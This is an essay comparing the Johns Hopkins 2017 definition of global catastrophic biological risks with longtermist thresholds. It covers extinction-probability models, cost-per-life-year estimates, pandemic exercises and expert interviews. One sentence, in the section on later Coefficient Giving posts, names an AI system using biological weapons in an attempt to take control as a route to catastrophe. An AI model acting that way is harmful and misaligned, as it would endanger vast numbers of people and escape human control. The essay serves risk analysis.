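# The Johns Hopkins definition of global catastrophic biological risks and the longtermist focus on existential catastrophe

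## What the Johns Hopkins definition says

Researchers agree that a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is a biological event that could cause disaster across the whole world, but they disagree about how bad the disaster has to be. The first working definition came in 2017 from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), a research group in Baltimore that studies epidemics, biological weapons and ways of preparing for both. Its roots are in practical public health. In the conference talk *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Center researcher Crystal Watson (2018) traces the Center back to D. A. Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox.

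GCBRs are a subset of global catastrophic risks, which are risks of very great harm on a worldwide scale from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change. The threshold for harm is a matter of convention, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely set it at 100 million deaths. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks and others use the two terms as synonyms, according to *The existential risk space of climate change*, a 2022 paper. The distinction is worth keeping because a plague could kill several hundred million people and still leave a civilisation that recovers. How much weight to put on that recovery depends partly on whether one accepts longtermism, the view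 that improving humanity's long-run future has great moral importance and should be a key aim of present decisions. Longtermist writers on biology tend to ask whether an event threatens humanity's long-term course, but the Johns Hopkins definition uses a different test.

Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and ten other members of the Center's staff wrote the definition in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), a six-page article in the July/August 2017 issue of *Health Security*, the Center's own peer-reviewed journal. The same issue included ten commentaries that the Center had invited. Tom Inglesby, the Center's director and a co-author, explained the motive in ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017). He said that many people in the profession had recognised that such risks existed but had not named them or spent enough time working out how one might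 come about.

Earlier that year the Center had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on these risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) describes the grant as Open Philanthropy's largest to date for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It also lists many government funders, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Homeland Security. Nick Alexopulos's press release for the Center, reproduced in the blog post *Biological Threats* (2021), lists the commentators. They included Jaime Yassif of Open Philanthropy, as well as Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote a piece and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a home of longtermist research. Other contributors came from the World Health Organization and several universities. Longtermists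 were therefore part of this conversation from its first issue.

### The event

The first sentence of the definition describes the event, and the second describes its consequences. The event must involve biological agents, which may emerge naturally, be released deliberately or escape from a laboratory. The definition therefore seems to cover agents of any origin, but read literally, "laboratory engineered and escaped" excludes an unmodified virus that escapes from a laboratory. That exclusion is almost certainly unintentional, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's annual report from the same year names SARS and smallpox among the few viruses whose accidental release could start an epidemic or pandemic.

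The agent also does not have to infect people. The Center's list of potential GCBRs includes threats to food supplies, and Watson describes a biological disruption that wipes out a major food source. ContagionLive quotes the paper: "not all GCBRs are pandemics and not all pandemics are GCBRs."

The result must be a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". "Widespread" is the easiest of the three adjectives to apply. Amesh Adalja, who also co-wrote the paper, applied it to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Adalja put the outbreak in a lower class, "critical regional importance". Ebola was lethal and frightening, and it overwhelmed the countries it reached, but it did not become a worldwide disaster.

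"Sudden" is harder to defend. Palmer, Tiu and two colleagues, all at Stanford University, criticized it in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of the ten commentaries. They argue that a surprise attack may be more likely to overwhelm controls, but that a catastrophe need not arrive quickly or all at once. Their examples include recurrent outbreaks in different places, several agents released at the same time, and a biological attack timed to coincide with a cyber attack. They also describe a slow degradation of a population's health, including its genes, that nobody notices until the damage is deep. A series of events could therefore qualify even if none of them would on its own.

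*Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, a 2025 paper, argues that many independent small events do not amount to an existential catastrophe. This is compatible with the position of Palmer and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Palmer and colleagues are discussing events that are not independent because they make one another worse, as when a second outbreak hits hospitals that the first has already emptied of staff and supplies. The two papers also use different thresholds, since a string of outbreaks could add up to a worldwide disaster without coming close to extinction.

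Some users of the definition already ignore the word "sudden". *For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on the ethics of state action, quotes the 2017 wording and gives extreme drug resistance across many pathogens as an example, though such resistance would probably build up over years.

### Why there is no death toll

The remaining term, "extraordinary", takes the place of the numerical threshold found in other definitions. Gregory Lewis, in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, sets that threshold at a tenth of the human population. According to ContagionLive, the Center instead considered a range of bad outcomes, including infertility. An agent that left much of a generation unable to have children might kill nobody, so a threshold of 100 million deaths would exclude it, but there would still be fewer students, then fewer workers and taxpayers.

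Palmer and colleagues side with the Center here, arguing that deaths are one measure of harm and probably not the best one. An agent that disables people over a long period could do more damage than one that kills, because its victims stop working and continue to need expensive care. The psychological and economic harm would then spread further and last longer than the harm from deaths alone.

The second sentence of the definition follows the same reasoning. It refers to "great suffering, loss of life, and sustained damage" to governments, international relations, economies, the stability of societies, or global security. Because the list uses "or", lasting harm to the world economy could be enough even if no government fell. "Sustained" is the only word in the definition that refers to duration, and it doesn't specify a length of time. Ten years of depressed trade and a permanent loss of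 industrial civilisation would both qualify, although they are very different outcomes for anyone who applies the long-run test.

Because the definition gives no number, careful readers can disagree about which events qualify. ContagionLive's report on the paper says that only a handful of candidates really meet the criteria, that the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic does not, and that HIV/AIDS may or may not, depending on one's perspective. HIV has spread across the world, killed tens of millions of people and done lasting damage to the countries it hit hardest. If HIV/AIDS fails the definition, the obvious reason is that it was not "sudden". Anyone persuaded by the Stanford objection to that word would have a strong reason to include HIV/AIDS.

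Palmer and colleagues complain that the definition "stops short of decisively classifying" past or possible future events. That is a little unfair in the case of H1N1, which the definition clearly classifies, but it holds for the cases people are likely to argue about. They trace the problem to an older dispute about global catastrophic risks in general, in which some writers hold that epidemics are the only historical examples and others deny that epidemics qualify. They want more specific accounts of catastrophic outcomes, including what it would mean to limit humanity's long-term potential. They still accept the Center's broad focus, because nobody yet knows which biological risks could lead to long-term disaster, and knowing what drives a risk helps people decide where to intervene even without a precise threshold. This seems right as a defence of a research programme, but it is less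 help to an official who has to divide one budget between two possible threats.

### The capacity test

The most distinctive clause comes at the end of the first sentence. It requires the disaster to be "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector "to control". Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on the strength of the response as well as the size of the threat.

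The capacity test is not enough on its own, since nobody can control the common cold, yet it is not a catastrophe. Palmer and colleagues write that the world could not contain the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic because of poor vaccine delivery and other weaknesses in public health systems. Yet the Center's paper rules out H1N1. These judgements can both be correct if H1N1 met the capacity test but was not "extraordinary", since it was far milder than the 1918 influenza. An event therefore has to be both uncontrolled and extremely severe to meet the definition, which gives no measure of severity.

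It is also somewhat unclear which capability the definition means. Watson paraphrases the test as an event that would quickly go beyond the "normal capabilities" of governments and companies. That is a lower bar than the paper's, because many emergencies exceed what institutions normally do but are brought under control with extra effort. "Collective capability" suggests everything that states and firms could manage if they acted together, which they often fail to do. An outbreak that the world could have stopped but did not is a GCBR under Watson's phrasing and arguably not under the original.

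On either reading, the test depends on preparedness, which changes over time. Smallpox is the best example, and most of the history here is in Watson's talk. After 1492, smallpox, measles and other diseases killed up to 90% of the native populations they reached in the Americas over about a century. No authority at the time could stop smallpox. In 1947, a single imported case in New York City led to only a handful of others, and about 2.5 million people got vaccinated. By 1977, the eradication campaign had reached the last natural case, at an estimated total cost of $300 million over roughly ten years. The virus was no milder than before, but a good vaccine, a cheap two-pronged needle and tens of thousands of quickly trained vaccinators had made it possible to control.

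After smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped routine vaccination and immunity faded as new generations grew up unvaccinated. Smallpox then became one of the viruses whose escape from a laboratory worries the Center. So the same pathogen can be a GCBR in one period, stop being one, and later become one again.

Capability also varies between countries. The Center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit security organisation) and the Economist Intelligence Unit developed the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates countries on their readiness for epidemics. According to the GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19*, 21 of the index's subindicators concern readiness for GCBRs. In 2019 three-quarters of countries scored low on a group of these capacities that included biosecurity, emergency response operations and the dispensing of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics).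 The definition gives no rule for combining such scores into a "collective" capability. For a contagious disease, the weakest countries may matter more than the average, because an outbreak that one of them cannot contain will spread to others.

This dependence on preparedness is a fault for a biologist who wants to know which organisms are dangerous, since the organism alone does not determine whether a threat qualifies. It suits a health ministry better, because a new vaccine can stop a threat from qualifying and neglect can make one qualify. Palmer and colleagues warn that fragile health systems could turn "otherwise manageable biological risks" into GCBRs. A definition based on a fixed death toll would not reflect either change until people had died.

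The test requires a forecast, though, and forecasts made early in an outbreak are poor. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wrote in another of the commentaries that if one event in the next 50 years kills 100 million people, there is a good chance that nobody will recognise its magnitude at the start, according to the press release in *Biological Threats*. The definition allows for this with "could lead to", which lets an event qualify on its potential. The phrase "if unchecked" in the definition's second sentence is more puzzling, because an event that nobody can control will presumably go unchecked. The most sensible reading is that people can still prevent such an event or prepare for it, even if they cannot control it once the outbreak has begun.

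The new label was not meant to divert attention from more common biological threats. In its annual report, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that smaller outbreaks get a "disproportionate share of attention" because they are frequent and their demands are urgent, but adds that it commits substantial effort to them. For example, its 2017 projects included a study of how officials communicated about Zika and a trip to Taipei to observe the annual influenza vaccination campaign.

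### A bar that has moved

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has not kept to one wording. Its 2018 report *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* repeats the 2017 definition word for word, but that same year Watson, who had helped write the definition, summarized it for effective altruists as "at the level of 1918 influenza pandemic and above". That pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, so the shorthand implies a death toll, which the definition had avoided. The shorthand is also hard to apply to an agent that causes mass infertility.

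Watson sets the threshold well below extinction. A listener asked whether 150 million deaths, the toll in a pandemic exercise the Center had just run, would bring humanity to the brink. Watson answered that people had shown resilience to pandemics on that scale before. Watson also said that some risks could "derail humanity, but not necessarily end humanity", and that there might be some existential ones.

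A year later, *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) used grander language, describing a GCBR as a biological development that could harm the human species as a whole or "radically change the course of human civilization". This short description omits the capacity test. Its second condition sounds much like the long-run test, but a development can qualify by meeting only the first, which is far looser. The 1918 influenza probably meets only the first, since it harmed people on every inhabited continent but few historians would say that it radically changed the course of civilisation.

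The change may have come more from the nature of the project than from a change of mind. Schoch-Spana and colleagues were studying how to talk about extreme risks, and the 44 experts they interviewed had no ready, shared definition of a GCBR. Before asking each expert for a definition, the team gave them a general description of a global catastrophic risk, taken from earlier literature. The report's own definition of a GCBR is almost identical to that description, with the word "biological" added.

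More recently, the Center has used plainer terms when addressing the US government. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Development of Medical Countermeasures Against the Most Dangerous Future Viral Threats* (2025) asks for federal support for vaccines, drugs and diagnostics. The phrase "most dangerous" ranks threats without setting a threshold. The paper argues that many of these products have no commercial market and take a long time to develop, so some of the work has to happen before the crisis. This argument still reflects the thinking behind the capacity test.

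Definitions elsewhere have continued to diverge. Yassif, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, set a higher threshold with Korol and Kane in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), which defines GCBRs by severe damage to civilisation, "potentially jeopardizing its long-term survival". *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 paper on how regions would withstand global catastrophes, is closer to Watson's shorthand, with direct deaths that could range from tens to hundreds of millions or more.

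## Why longtermist writers set a higher bar

The long-run test is whether an event would damage humanity's prospects over thousands or millions of years. Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in a 2020 report for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address pressing global problems. In his version, a GCBR must threaten great harm to human welfare worldwide and also jeopardise humanity's long-term trajectory. Lewis admits that the long-term condition is much harder to judge. People can at least try to count deaths, but they have no example of a global civilisation collapsing from which to judge whether one would recover.

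### A tenth of humanity

Lewis's threshold of a tenth of humanity is only a rough indicator. In 2020 it meant about 780 million deaths, nearly eight times the 100 million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for a global catastrophe. Lewis calls the 10% figure "guesswork". The main reason Lewis gives for it is that it lies at the upper limit of the disasters in human history. By the estimates Lewis uses, the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population, the 1918 influenza 2.5% to 5%, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian about 3%.

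Lewis doesn't think any of these clearly qualifies. The Black Death never reached the Americas, and the 1918 influenza spread almost everywhere but had a fairly limited effect on history. The epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas crippled whole societies but had little effect on world population. Lewis calls such events "near-GCBRs". Diseases have caused each kind of damage somewhere, but no single disease has caused all of it worldwide. The evidence is also shaky, because ancient death tolls are mostly educated guesses. For the Plague of Justinian, Lewis cites a survey of papyri, inscriptions and pollen that found little sign of a major disaster.

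A historical maximum is also an odd threshold for ruining civilisation, since civilisation survived it. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, on the same plague. Ord points out that the affected regions lost 25% to 50% of their people and recovered, and infers that civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide. If Ord is right, a 10% threshold is too low. Lewis accepts that others may reasonably set the bar higher or lower, and that a lower bar would shift priorities back towards conventional ones.

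### Whether survivors would rebuild

How high to set the bar depends mainly on whether humanity could recover. Lewis considers an event that kills 99% of humanity. It would leave about 78 million people, far more than the estimated populations of prehistory, which lasted for some 200,000 years. The survivors would also start with much more knowledge and technology than their ancestors had. The Earth would stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so even a recovery that took ten thousand years would be quick by comparison.

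If this is right, a 99% die-off probably would not end humanity's prospects, and a longtermist should put most effort into preventing extinction. This conclusion follows from counting everyone who might live afterwards, but it is uncomfortable because it treats the loss of the last 78 million people as far worse than the loss of the first 7.7 billion.

Lewis gives several reasons to doubt that recovery is so reliable. Humanity has gone from the Stone Age to industry only once, and may have been lucky. One catastrophe could set off others that together prevent recovery. A rebuilt civilisation might also be more warlike or totalitarian than today's, and so worse at surviving later dangers. Finally, a large biological disaster could be a sign of wider trouble, since a world in which weapons of mass destruction have spread is badly placed to handle other new technologies. If permanent collapse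 is a real possibility, or if one disaster makes later ones likelier, then catastrophes well short of extinction also matter for the long run.

### Three guesses at the chance of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to quantify the extreme end of the range. They first give reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. A pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, adds that any remaining people would have to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie also note that disease has wiped out some amphibians and one species of rat, and that the Western Abenaki people of North America lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. They don't think any existing disease combines the worst traits, but they worry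 that biotechnology could produce one that does.

The companion paper *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* focused on human intent. It argued that "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk comes from human agency (quoted in Conn, 2017, *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*). It also called for a community where health security specialists and researchers on global catastrophic risk could work on their overlapping interests.

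Because human extinction has no precedent, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability in three ways. The simplest uses an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. These are opinions from a self-selected group, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call them "highly subjective and unreliable".

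The laboratory model starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance that an accident in US research on potentially pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting risk is 0.00016% to 0.008% per century.

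The remaining model uses a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, the factor is about three. Extrapolating this pattern implies that 0.0014% of attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a death toll leads to extinction, the extinction risk is 0.014% per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.005%.

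The highest of all these estimates is more than 12,000 times the lowest. The power-law model is especially fragile because it applies a pattern from attacks that killed thousands at most to one that would kill most of humanity. Lewis, who shares the concern about extinction, calls this an "extremely large leap of extrapolation". Millett and Snyder-Beattie intend the models only for rough comparisons, and they suspect that the laboratory and power-law estimates are too low because neither model includes future advances in biotechnology.

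### The price of a life-year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare threats by the cost of saving one life-year (one year of life for one person). They calculate this as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of a protective programme, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each event would destroy, and R is the share of the risk the programme removes.

They set C at $250 billion, roughly the price of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, so they use 20% for ordinary biological attacks. For existential risks they use only 1%, because someone would probably have designed such a weapon to defeat medical countermeasures.

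For extinction, L is the 1.6 × 10^16 life-years that a population of 10 billion would live if it lasted another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did. The results table uses 10^16. With the survey's 2% chance of extinction, the programme saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01 life-years, or 2 trillion, so its $250 billion cost works out to $0.125 per life-year.

An "indicative disaster" is a biological attack that happens about once a century and kills 10,000 to 100,000 people. If each death loses 50 life-years and the same programme reduces the risk by 20%, it saves between 100,000 and 1 million life-years. Each life-year saved therefore costs $250,000 to $2.5 million, at least two million times as much as one saved by reducing the risk of extinction.

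### The missing row

The results table goes from disasters that kill up to 100,000 people to human extinction. It has no row for a global catastrophe of 100 million deaths, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie define that category earlier in the paper. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing the two definitions, because a disaster on that scale could meet the Center's definition without coming close to causing extinction.

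The table below fills the gap with two illustrative rows that are not from the paper. One uses an assumed 10% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The other uses the survey's 2% chance of extinction but counts only the 7 billion people alive in 2017, at 50 life-years each.

| Threat | Expected events per century | Life-years lost per event | Risk reduction | Cost per life-year |
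|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, 100,000 deaths (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | 1 | 5 million | 20% | $250,000 |
| Catastrophe, 100 million deaths (illustration) | 0.1 | 5 billion | 20% | $2,500 |
| Extinction, present lives only (illustration) | 0.02 | 350 billion | 1% | about $3,600 |
| Extinction, future lives included (survey model) | 0.02 | 10^16 | 1% | $0.125 |
| Extinction, future lives included (lowest laboratory estimate) | 0.0000016 | 10^16 | 1% | about $1,600 |

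If future generations are not counted, reducing the risk of extinction costs about the same as reducing the risk of the catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The large gap between the two therefore comes from counting future generations.

The near-tie depends on uncertain assumptions. The assumed 10% is modest compared with the 2008 survey's median estimate of a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100. The assumed 20% reduction may be generous, since an attacker could design even a less than existential weapon to defeat medicines. If the programme removed only 1% of that risk, the cost would rise to $50,000 per life-year.

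The formula's result also depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If a catastrophe with 100 million deaths had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent collapse, the same odds Millett and Snyder-Beattie use in their laboratory model, the expected loss of future life would be 200 times the direct loss. The cost of saving a life-year would then fall from $2,500 to about $12. Even slight doubts about recovery therefore give a longtermist a strong reason to care about catastrophes of this size.

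### When future benefits count for less

Most governments answer to living people, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat the calculation with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 5%, the survey model gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. That still compares well with health spending in rich countries, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat anything under $100,000 as reasonable for a year of healthy life. They accept that ordinary healthcare is the better purchase on the figures from the laboratory and power-law models, which range from $190,000 to $16 million.

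For a government that discounts the future, the case therefore depends on which probability it accepts. Scaling the published figures puts the cost at $100,000 when the chance of extinction is about 1 in 4,000 per century. The survey's estimates are above that probability, and the other models' estimates are below it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie state a stricter threshold of 0.0001 a year, or about 1% per century.

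### Are the estimates exaggerated?

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, has argued in a long series of blog posts that longtermists overstate existential risks. In one post he criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie for giving little credible support for their estimates. In the next he criticises Ord, who estimates in *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 200 times the highest result from the laboratory and power-law models, though it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

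Thorstad argues that most conceivable events have a far smaller chance of ending humanity than people suppose, perhaps 1 in 10 billion or less, so an estimate of 1 in 30 needs detailed support. Ord's evidence includes laboratory escapes, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology to more people. Thorstad accepts much of this but denies that it leads to extinction. The worst outbreak in the Gryphon Scientific assessment killed 80 million people, and a weapons expert he quotes concluded that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle. Ord, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also believe that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the 1990s, wanted to destroy humanity, but Thorstad says that it did not.

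Readers of the post raised two good objections. Thorstad had argued that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe in 10,000 repeats of COVID-19, and one reader replied that the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. Another pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, so the limits of amateur biology in 2023 are weak evidence of what amateurs could do in 2085. These objections weaken the argument from past failures, but they don't provide the evidence that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 lacks. Thorstad's evidence for an expert consensus is also thin. The post cites only a few papers for it, though Lewis also has the impression that many experts are sceptical.

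Thorstad seems right that Ord's figure lacks good support, but it would have to be far too high to change the longtermist ranking. With future generations included, reducing extinction risk costs less per life-year than reducing the risk of the illustrative 100-million-death catastrophe, as long as the probability of extinction is above 1 in a million per century. That threshold is about 30,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. At 1 in 10 billion, however, the cost would be $25 million per life-year, and even someone who cared deeply about future generations would do better to work on smaller disasters.

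### Leaving future generations out

Some longtermists think governments shouldn't rely on the argument from future generations at all. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, say the argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would not accept that. They instead propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values a policy largely by what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

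Their main example is a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, which is low by US agency standards, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit is still $646 billion. They also expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the most effective measures would pass the cost-benefit test. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges, which would save few people now but could help survivors rebuild.

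This is a good answer to people who reject longtermism, but not to Thorstad. Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates largely from Ord, including about 3% for engineered pandemics, and the risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is their own judgement. If the true risks are thousands of times smaller, no programme could reduce them by that much. Their benefit-cost ratio covers all three dangers together, so it doesn't show that the biological part alone would pass a cost-benefit test.

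### A shift from extinction to collapse

Snyder-Beattie has since moved from research to funding. The staff profile *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* lists over $200 million in grants that Snyder-Beattie directed at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and an earlier Johns Hopkins biosecurity fellowship. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes, which is close to the 2008 survey's estimate and far above those of the conservative 2017 models. Snyder-Beattie also compared civilisation to riding a bicycle, which needs momentum and is hard to restart after a collapse.

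A later post from the Coefficient Giving team, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, gives collapse more weight than direct extinction, which its author now thinks biological threats are unlikely to cause, "even in exotic cases". The author now thinks most of the existential risk comes from indirect routes. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use biological weapons in an attempt to take control. With less confidence, the author would give a fairly similar breakdown of the sources of risk for any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people.

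The evidence for such breakdowns is still weak. The sequel, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, rates deliberate misuse as much more dangerous than accidents by well-meaning scientists, but says its figures are based on "vibes and heuristics". If most of the existential risk comes from collapse, Lewis's question about whether survivors could rebuild matters more than it did when longtermists were mainly worried about a disease that killed everyone.

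## Which events and policies the two tests rank differently

An ordinary influenza season fails both tests, and a plague that killed most of humanity would pass both. The table applies the Center's full definition and the long-run test to six real and imagined events. Verdicts marked "Stated" come from Watson, for the Center, or from Lewis's report for 80,000 Hours. Those marked "Inferred" follow from the definition but appear in neither source.

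| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | The Center's definition | The long-run test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 7 million recorded; about 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | 0.1% to 0.2% | Unclear: nobody controlled it, but it was much milder than 1918 (inferred) | No: far below a tenth of humanity (stated) |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 2.5% to 5% | Yes: it is the Center's informal benchmark (stated) | No: limited effect on history (stated) |
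| Clade X exercise | Over 150 million | About 2% | Yes: a "catastrophic outcome" (stated) | No: below a tenth of humanity (inferred) |
| Worst-case antimicrobial resistance | 100 million over 35 years | About 1.3% | Unclear: vast harm, but slow (inferred) | No: humanity has lived without antibiotics before (stated) |
| Black Death | 20–75 million | About 10% | Yes: uncontrollable at the time, with lasting damage (inferred) | Borderline: a "near-GCBR" (stated) |
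| Engineered pathogen that kills most people | Over 4 billion | Over 50% | Yes: beyond any control (inferred) | Yes, unless recovery is nearly certain (inferred) |

The recorded deaths for COVID-19 come from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, and the higher figure is a World Health Organization estimate that *For the Good of the Globe* cites. COVID-19 fits the Center's definition better than its death toll suggests, because governments failed to contain it and it cost trillions of dollars, although its relative mildness counts against it. Yassif and colleagues, who use a higher threshold, say it falls short and call it a "warning shot".

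### Between 1% and 10% of humanity

The tests disagree most clearly about events that kill between about 1% and 10% of humanity, or roughly 80 million to 800 million people today. In Clade X, a pandemic exercise that the Center ran in 2018, former senior US officials responded to a fictional engineered virus that attackers had released in several parts of the world. The virus spread about as easily as SARS, and its fatality rate was higher than that of the 1918 influenza but far below Ebola's. It killed more than 150 million people within about 18 months, which puts it near the bottom of the range. Watson's main lessons were the need for faster vaccine production, better planning and more international cooperation, all of which would help in any severe pandemic.

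The Center's shorthand, which puts GCBRs at the level of 1918 or above, could refer to the number of deaths or to the share of the population killed. The imaginary virus killed more people than the 1918 influenza but a smaller share of the population. Killing the same share today would mean 200 million to 400 million deaths. By share, then, the Center's own example of a catastrophe doesn't qualify.

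This disputed range may also contain most of the risk. 80,000 Hours reports estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experienced forecasters and subject experts about extreme events. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 ranged from 4% to 10%. For a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10%, they ranged from about 1% to 3%. Comparing medians is crude, but it suggests that about seven in ten engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity would kill less than 10%. 80,000 Hours warns that there is little evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead, and that the experts already worked on catastrophic risks.

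### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them, is a harder case than Clade X because the harm builds up slowly. One hundred million deaths over 35 years average about 2.9 million a year, well below the yearly excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19.

Lewis takes the figure from modelling by KPMG and RAND Europe, which also projected a loss of 2% to 3.5% of world GDP, and thinks even these estimates are too pessimistic. In one scenario, every pathogen becomes fully resistant within 15 years, although many organisms have stayed susceptible to the same drugs for decades. The models also leave out any response, such as more research into new drugs. But Lewis's main reason for excluding resistance is that humanity spent most of its past without antibiotics, so losing them would return people to conditions they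 have already survived.

Lewis cites Saskia Popescu as a possible dissenter. Popescu argues that resistance could make an influenza pandemic deadlier, since many influenza deaths come from bacterial infections that follow the virus. If resistance undid every medical advance since 1918, and a virus like that year's influenza killed the same share of humanity, 200 million to 400 million people would die, by rough arithmetic. That would easily meet the Center's definition, but it would be at most half of what Lewis requires.

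The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2018 report on pandemic pathogens gives another reason to take antibiotic resistance seriously. The Center ranked viruses above bacteria partly because doctors have broad-spectrum drugs for bacteria but not for viruses. If antibiotics stopped working, some bacteria would become much harder to control. A strict reading of "sudden" could exclude the slow spread of resistance, but it would still include any fast outbreak that resistance made uncontrollable.

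### What experts had in mind

In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed experts from 19 disciplines and 11 countries, who had no shared definition of a GCBR. Most named natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza and the Black Death, which Lewis counts only as near-GCBRs. Some included malaria, dengue and HIV/AIDS, which kill millions of people but not all at once. One historian described how syphilis reduced fertility in Hawai'i for generations, a harm that a count of deaths from the disease would largely miss.

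The experts who named engineered agents came closer to applying the long-run test. They thought such agents were more likely than natural ones to cause a permanent loss of population or human potential, because humanity has adapted and recovered after every natural pandemic so far. Some added that a very lethal natural pathogen tends to kill people before they can pass it on. They worried more about a synthesised smallpox virus, because nobody would be immune.

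Several interviewees warned that the term GCBR could alienate the Global South. It separates rare worldwide disasters from diseases that already kill many people in poor countries, so it could look like a "boutique interest of the developed world". This objection applies more strongly to longtermists than to the Center, because it is hard to see how malaria could meet the long-run test, while some of the Center's interviewees were willing to call it a GCBR.

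Most interviewees who saw this difficulty still wanted a serious effort to persuade poorer countries. Several recommended investing in health services that would help with cholera and malaria now and with a new pandemic later. This recommendation depends on whether the same services would help with both.

### Rain and hurricanes

Many interviewees thought that preparing for routine outbreaks would also help in a catastrophe, because a country would use the same staff and systems in both. One expert pointed out that a disease cannot kill 10,000 people without first killing 1,000 and escaping control, so anyone who worries about 5 billion deaths should also worry about 5,000. A minority disagreed. One of them contrasted preparing for a "rainy day in Florida" with preparing for a major hurricane, and warned that politicians would not give catastrophic risks enough money or attention if they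 seemed routine.

Inglesby, the Center's director, holds a view close to the majority's. In remarks that Lewis quotes, Inglesby says that natural catastrophes would emerge from the same "frothy ocean" of infections as ordinary epidemics, and that patients would need the same hospitals, medicines and vaccines. He also fears that a separate field would lose credibility with other scientists, who might see it as a threat to their work on diseases that are killing people now. But he accepts that some tasks, such as arms control and rules for risky research, fall outside everyday public health.

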